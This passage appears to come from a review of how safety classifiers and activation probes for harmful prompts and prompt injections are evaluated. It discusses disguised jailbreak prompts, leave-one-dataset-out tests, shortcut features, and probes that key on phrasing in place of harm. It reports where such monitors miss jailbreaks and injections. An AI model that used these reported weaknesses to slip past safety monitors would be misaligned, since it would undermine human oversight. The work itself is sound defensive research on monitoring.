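Every model does worse on disguised prompts, but the size of the gap varies widely. The two Aegis models differ mainly in how readily they flag a text, yet the gap is twice as large for the permissive one. Part of the difficulty therefore depends on the flagging threshold, and a cautious classifier can reduce it without interpreting the prompts any better.

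WildGuard has the smallest gap, partly because it was trained on disguised prompts made by the same process as those in the test. When Rao and colleagues removed these prompts from its training data, its F1 on the disguised part of the test fell from 85.5 to 77.1. That is still far above Llama Guard 2, so training on such prompts explains only some of WildGuard's lead. The rest of its training data uses the test's definition of harm, which probably also helps.

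Disguising a prompt also makes some classification tasks harder than others. WildGuard's F1 for judging whether an answer is harmful falls from 81.5 when the prompt is plain to 68.4 when it is disguised, while its F1 for recognising a refusal barely changes, from 88.6 to 88.5.

Newer general models score little better than GPT-4 on WildGuardTest as a whole. GPT-4 had an F1 of 87.9 on the test's prompts in 2024. In later tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 had 89.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra had 88.1. These figures combine the disguised prompts with the others, so they don't show whether the disguised ones are still harder. Annotators probably disagreed on about a third of the prompts, and many of the remaining errors may be on those.

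Selecting by form does not favour wrong labels the way selecting by errors does. The disguised part contains wrong labels only as often as annotators misjudge disguised prompts, though they probably misjudge these more often than plain ones, because a disguise can mislead people too.

### Prompts unlike the training data

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, chose hard prompts by their distance from the training set. They built HERALD, a probe that measures how strongly a prompt's activations point in a "harmful" direction at each layer and classifies the prompt from seven features of those measurements. They trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on WildJailbreak, among other datasets. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share a method for making disguised prompts, so a high score on WildJailbreak could partly reflect similarity between the training and test prompts.

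To check, they selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts with two filters. The first kept prompts that share less than 7% of their two-word sequences with the training data, a cut-off set at the tenth percentile. The second kept only prompts with a type of disguise absent from WildGuardMix. It is doubtful that the second filter worked as described, because both datasets drew their disguises from the same kind of pool.

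| F1 | WildJailbreak | Low-overlap prompts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo 2 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| HERALD on Llama 3.1 | 95.8 | 93.1 | 2.7 |
| Embedding classifier on OLMo 2 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 4.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 96.9 | 94.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 1.6 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that familiarity is not the main reason for HERALD's high score, and the table supports this conclusion. The two guard models, which they say have no overlap with WildGuardMix, also fell by about 2.2 points on average, which suggests that these prompts are harder in general. Unfamiliarity therefore needs to explain only about half a point of HERALD's fall.

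The evidence for HERALD's lead is weaker. The text reports a lead of 2.5 to 3 points over the guard models on the low-overlap prompts. The table, however, shows leads of 0.9 and 1.5 points with OLMo 2, and with Llama 3.1 HERALD scores below both guard models. With 412 prompts, a score near 95 has a margin of error of about 2 points, so none of these models is clearly ahead.

A prompt is "hard" in this sense only relative to a particular training set. The 412 prompts may not be hard for a guard model trained on WildJailbreak itself, and anyone with different training data has to run the filters again. Counting shared word sequences also misses paraphrases. "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" and "Best way to remove a merlot stain from a rug" have no two-word sequence in common, but a classifier trained on one will easily classify the other.

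The filters don't use the labels, so they aren't directly biased towards mislabelled prompts. But the reliability of the labels depends on where the 412 prompts came from. WildJailbreak's evaluation split, whose labels had extra checks, has about 2,250 prompts, and a tenth of that is only 225. Unless the cut-off was calculated on another collection, many of the 412 must come from the training split, where the labels are based on the instructions used to write the prompts and an automatic filter.

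### Which selections need a fresh human check

OR-Bench-Hard-1K most needs a human check, because models wrote and labelled its prompts and the selection rule tends to pick the ones they mislabelled. Any test built from a classifier's errors also needs one. The annotators should see neither the old label nor the classifier's prediction, and they should also check items that the classifier appeared to get right. In the example of 1,000 items, the classifier agrees with 2.5 wrong labels, and a review of its errors alone would miss them.

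The disguised part of WildGuardTest already has three human votes per prompt, so adding votes on the prompts where annotators disagreed would be more useful than relabelling all of it. HERALD's subset needs checking if its prompts came from the training split. Relabelling all 412 of them would cost about $660, at the roughly $1.61 per item that WildGuardTest's annotation seems to have cost.

GuardReasoner's hard examples are for training, so a few wrong labels matter less than they would in a test set. Checking 400 of them at random would show whether the share of wrong labels is near 5% or near 50%.

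## Testing on datasets left out of training

A safety classifier can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. If the harmful training prompts are all short commands from one benchmark and the harmless ones are all office emails, the classifier can separate them perfectly by greetings, signatures and length, without learning to detect harm. Testing on more prompts from the same two collections won't expose this problem, but researchers can expose it by testing on a dataset left entirely out of training.

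### Eighteen datasets, left out in turn

Fomin ran this test in *When Benchmarks Lie* on 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" is broader here than "harmful" because it includes attempts to extract a secret password, as well as prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or document that an AI agent reads. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left six with only malicious texts, five with only harmless ones and six with both.

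The main classifier is a linear probe on the last layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For ordinary cross-validation, Fomin split all the texts at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Every dataset therefore appeared in both the training and test data. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, as Sim and Park did with their seven benchmarks.

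| AUROC | Cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, which is 22 times as many.

A high cross-validation score is weak evidence that a classifier detects harm, because a classifier could get one just by identifying which dataset each text came from. With the dataset sizes that Fomin reports, a rule that always identified the dataset and scored each text by the share of malicious texts in it would have an AUROC of 0.97. If the rule instead gave every text its dataset's more common label, its accuracy would be 90%. The AUROC of 0.97 is higher than any of the four probes achieved on left-out datasets.

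The fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 may overstate how much worse the probe ranks texts. The lower figure pools scores from 17 different probes. If one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, texts from different datasets can be ranked in the wrong order even when each probe ranks the dataset it was tested on well. The scales did differ, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. AUROC within a single mixed dataset avoids this problem, and it ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

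The shortcut from source to label doesn't fully explain the gap, because the probe also did worse on mixed datasets when Fomin left them out of training. Knowing that a text comes from a mixed dataset reveals little about its label. However, the two halves of a mixed dataset can differ in ways specific to that dataset, such as one template for the attacks and another for the harmless texts. The gap averaged 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin excluded the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of it is malicious. The paper also gives a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this doesn't fit its main results. The probe was 63.1% accurate on BIPIA when it was left out, so its accuracy there can have fallen by at most 36.9 points.

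Results on a left-out dataset also depend heavily on the model. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with Llama Guard 3, setting the probe's threshold so that both flagged 3% of harmless texts. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests and the probe caught 63.9%, but the probe caught more jailbreaks (55.6%, compared with 28.9% for Llama Guard). The comparison may favour Llama Guard, because Fomin could not leave any dataset out of Llama Guard's training.

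### Measuring reliance on one dataset

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each text came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations of the last layer and 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Always choosing the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time.

The source is therefore easy to read from the activations, but this doesn't prove that a harm classifier relies on it. To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin defined a retention measure:

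rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all three datasets, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.1 when the first, second and third are left out in turn. Its retention is 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05, so nearly all of its weight came from the third dataset.

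Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. For Llama, the count ranges from 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 to 28 with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious texts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked like real signs of an attack. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single dataset.

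A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Deleting the 14 features lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, so other features apparently carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

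### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on the source:

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best reveal the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight texts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight texts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
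| Give each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless texts | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None comes close to the gap of about 8 points. Removing the directions that reveal which dataset an example came from probably made results worse because those directions also help to detect attacks. They contain 9.2% of the harm probe's weight, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. Removing them raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

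A more basic limitation of reweighting is that it cannot add examples. If a dataset contains only harmful prompts, someone has to add harmless prompts in the same style before the classifier can train on any.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that look for injections in the output of an agent's tools. Text lengths and position in the conversation alone, without any language model, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. The researchers then added matched harmless examples to the training data, including the same conversations without the injection and harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six models, false alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the harmless text formatted like one. These results are for applications that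 appeared in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but how many attacks the probes caught depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold.

Changing the activations a probe is trained on can also help a little. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. On nine left-out datasets, average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, which had little room to improve. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well on Llama, adding 3.6 points. But AUROC alone would not have shown the difference that matters to an operator. At a 1% false-positive rate, the meaningful labels raised Llama's recall by 19.6 points, while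 "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4.

### Separating wording from harm

Fomin's test shows that probes lose accuracy on new datasets but doesn't show what they learned instead of harm, which Wang and colleagues investigated in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes, trained on BeaverTails questions and Alpaca's ordinary instructions, missed most of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. With ForbiddenQuestions in place of BeaverTails, none of the seven probes flagged more than 7.5% of HarmBench, and three flagged 0.5% or less. A likely reason is that the harmful training examples were questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as safe would classify nearly everything in HarmBench as safe.

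Two controlled experiments support this kind of explanation. The researchers trained probes to separate harmful prompts from Alpaca's instructions. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in those prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should pass the new prompts. Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their phrasing but not their meaning. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that the probes flagged as malicious:

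| | AdvBench, words replaced | AdvBench, then paraphrased | HarmBench, words replaced | HarmBench, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The prompts in each pair of columns are equally harmless, so the fall must come from the phrasing. Across all the dataset combinations the researchers tried, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the prompts with replaced words. Other layers and classifier types gave similar results. The language models themselves could recognise the harm. When the researchers asked three of them directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly.

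The experiments lack a control that paraphrases the original harmful prompts. If the probes classified those paraphrases as harmless, they would be responding almost entirely to phrasing, but if they still flagged them, they must have learned something about harm as well. GPT-4o was also instructed to choose replacements that resemble the original words, which may have made the harmless prompts unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. Finally, phrasing alone was enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts in the training data, so the results show what probes learn from such data, not the most that a probe can learn.

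Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used training data in which alarming words do not reveal the label. The probes learned from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share words like "kill", and Tsatsos compared them with a classifier that sees only sequences of characters:

| AUROC | Probes on four models | Text only |
|---|---|---|
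| XSTest, prompt types left out of training | 0.878 to 0.931 | 0.728 |
| OR-Bench, never used in training | 0.669 to 0.840 | 0.640 |

A probe can therefore detect more than wording when its training data requires it, but it loses much of this advantage on prompts that other people collected differently. The threshold transferred even worse than the ranking. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. Models labelled OR-Bench's prompts, and some of those labelled "safe" are probably harmful, so the true AUROC there may be higher.

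### What shared authorship removes

Real-user data can make it harder for a classifier to guess labels from the source of a prompt. In ToxicChat, harmful and harmless prompts come from visitors to the same website in the same two weeks, so the source is almost no help in predicting the label. But when a training set combines real harmless prompts with model-written harmful ones, the source reveals the label. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple linear classifier distinguished real users from users played by 14 language models with 94.7% to 99.6% accuracy. Those conversations were about coding and writing, but if model-written harmful requests are as easy to distinguish, a safety classifier could get nearly every label right by detecting model-written text. To avoid this, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the harmful and harmless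 prompts in its synthetic data the same borrowed style.

The shortcut can return when someone combines a real-user set with other data. About 7.1% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, so a classifier that recognises the style of its users can learn that such prompts are usually safe. Suppose the content of a prompt would justify a score of 80% if harmful and harmless prompts were equally common, which is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by ToxicChat's odds of harm gives

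4 × (0.071 / 0.929) = 0.31

or a score of 23%, below the usual threshold of 50%. That is the right score for a prompt from the Vicuna demo. It is wrong for a prompt in the same style on a site where harmful requests are more common.

Real-user datasets also reflect when, where and from whom they were collected. ToxicChat contains jailbreak texts that people were copying from the web in spring 2023, and a classifier can learn those texts without learning the method behind them. Some heavy WildChat users sent one template repeatedly. If one of them used it mainly for explicit stories, a classifier can learn to treat its opening words as a sign of harm. Cross-validation within one such dataset can't reveal whether a classifier relies on these patterns, because every part shares them. Leaving out whole users or months would be a better check. Seegmiller and Preum found that WildChat prompts from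 different places barely resemble each other, which suggests leaving out places too.

Even a left-out dataset of single messages differs from the conversations in a working service. *FLAME* (2025), which describes a moderation system, reports that false-positive rates in production can be 1.8 times those in isolated testing, and stresses the need to consider whole user sessions. A classifier has more chances to produce a false positive in a long conversation.

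### From synthetic data to real users, and back

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence on training with synthetic data. The researchers trained probes on messages written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, five of them written by humans. The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved the probes significantly.

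The probes were trained to detect situations with serious consequences, such as a medical emergency, and many of these are not harmful requests. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the test measures whether a probe trained on synthetic text can reproduce GPT-4o's labels on human text. The researchers discarded ambiguous cases, which made the test easier than real traffic.

Checkervarty's results for harmful replies are less encouraging. Probes trained on 590 synthetic examples had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 on three of the test sets but only 0.74 on the one taken from people's conversations with a chatbot. Probes trained on matching real examples had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every set.

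But the harmful conversations in that weakest set came from one collection, of red-team attempts, and the harmless ones came from another, of preferred answers from HH-RLHF. A probe trained on matching data could therefore learn to tell the collections apart, which a probe trained on synthetic data could not do. This shortcut may explain as much of the difference between 0.74 and 0.99 as any weakness of synthetic data does.

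Other comparisons change more than the origin of the text. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language models used as moderators did well on synthetic benchmarks and poorly on real tweets, but tweets differ from chatbot prompts, and the datasets may define hate differently. The RoBERTa model that did badly on ToxicChat in 2023 was trained on older datasets, none of which consisted of prompts to a modern chatbot. Geometry-Lite, which had an AUROC of 0.80 on ToxicChat, was trained on a mixture of human and synthetic prompts.

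None of these experiments trains a classifier only on real users' prompts and tests it on synthetic ones. Geometry-Lite did very well on WildJailbreak when that dataset was left out of training, but only part of its training data came from ToxicChat. A direct comparison would train one classifier on real prompts and another on synthetic ones, then test both on new prompts of each kind. The two training sets would need the same number of prompts and the same share of harmful ones, with labels from the same people under one policy. If only the classifier trained on synthetic prompts lost accuracy on the kind it was not trained on, real prompts would be the better training data. If both lost about the same amount, the drop would reflect a difference between the two kinds of text, and a low score on real users' prompts would not show that those prompts are harder.
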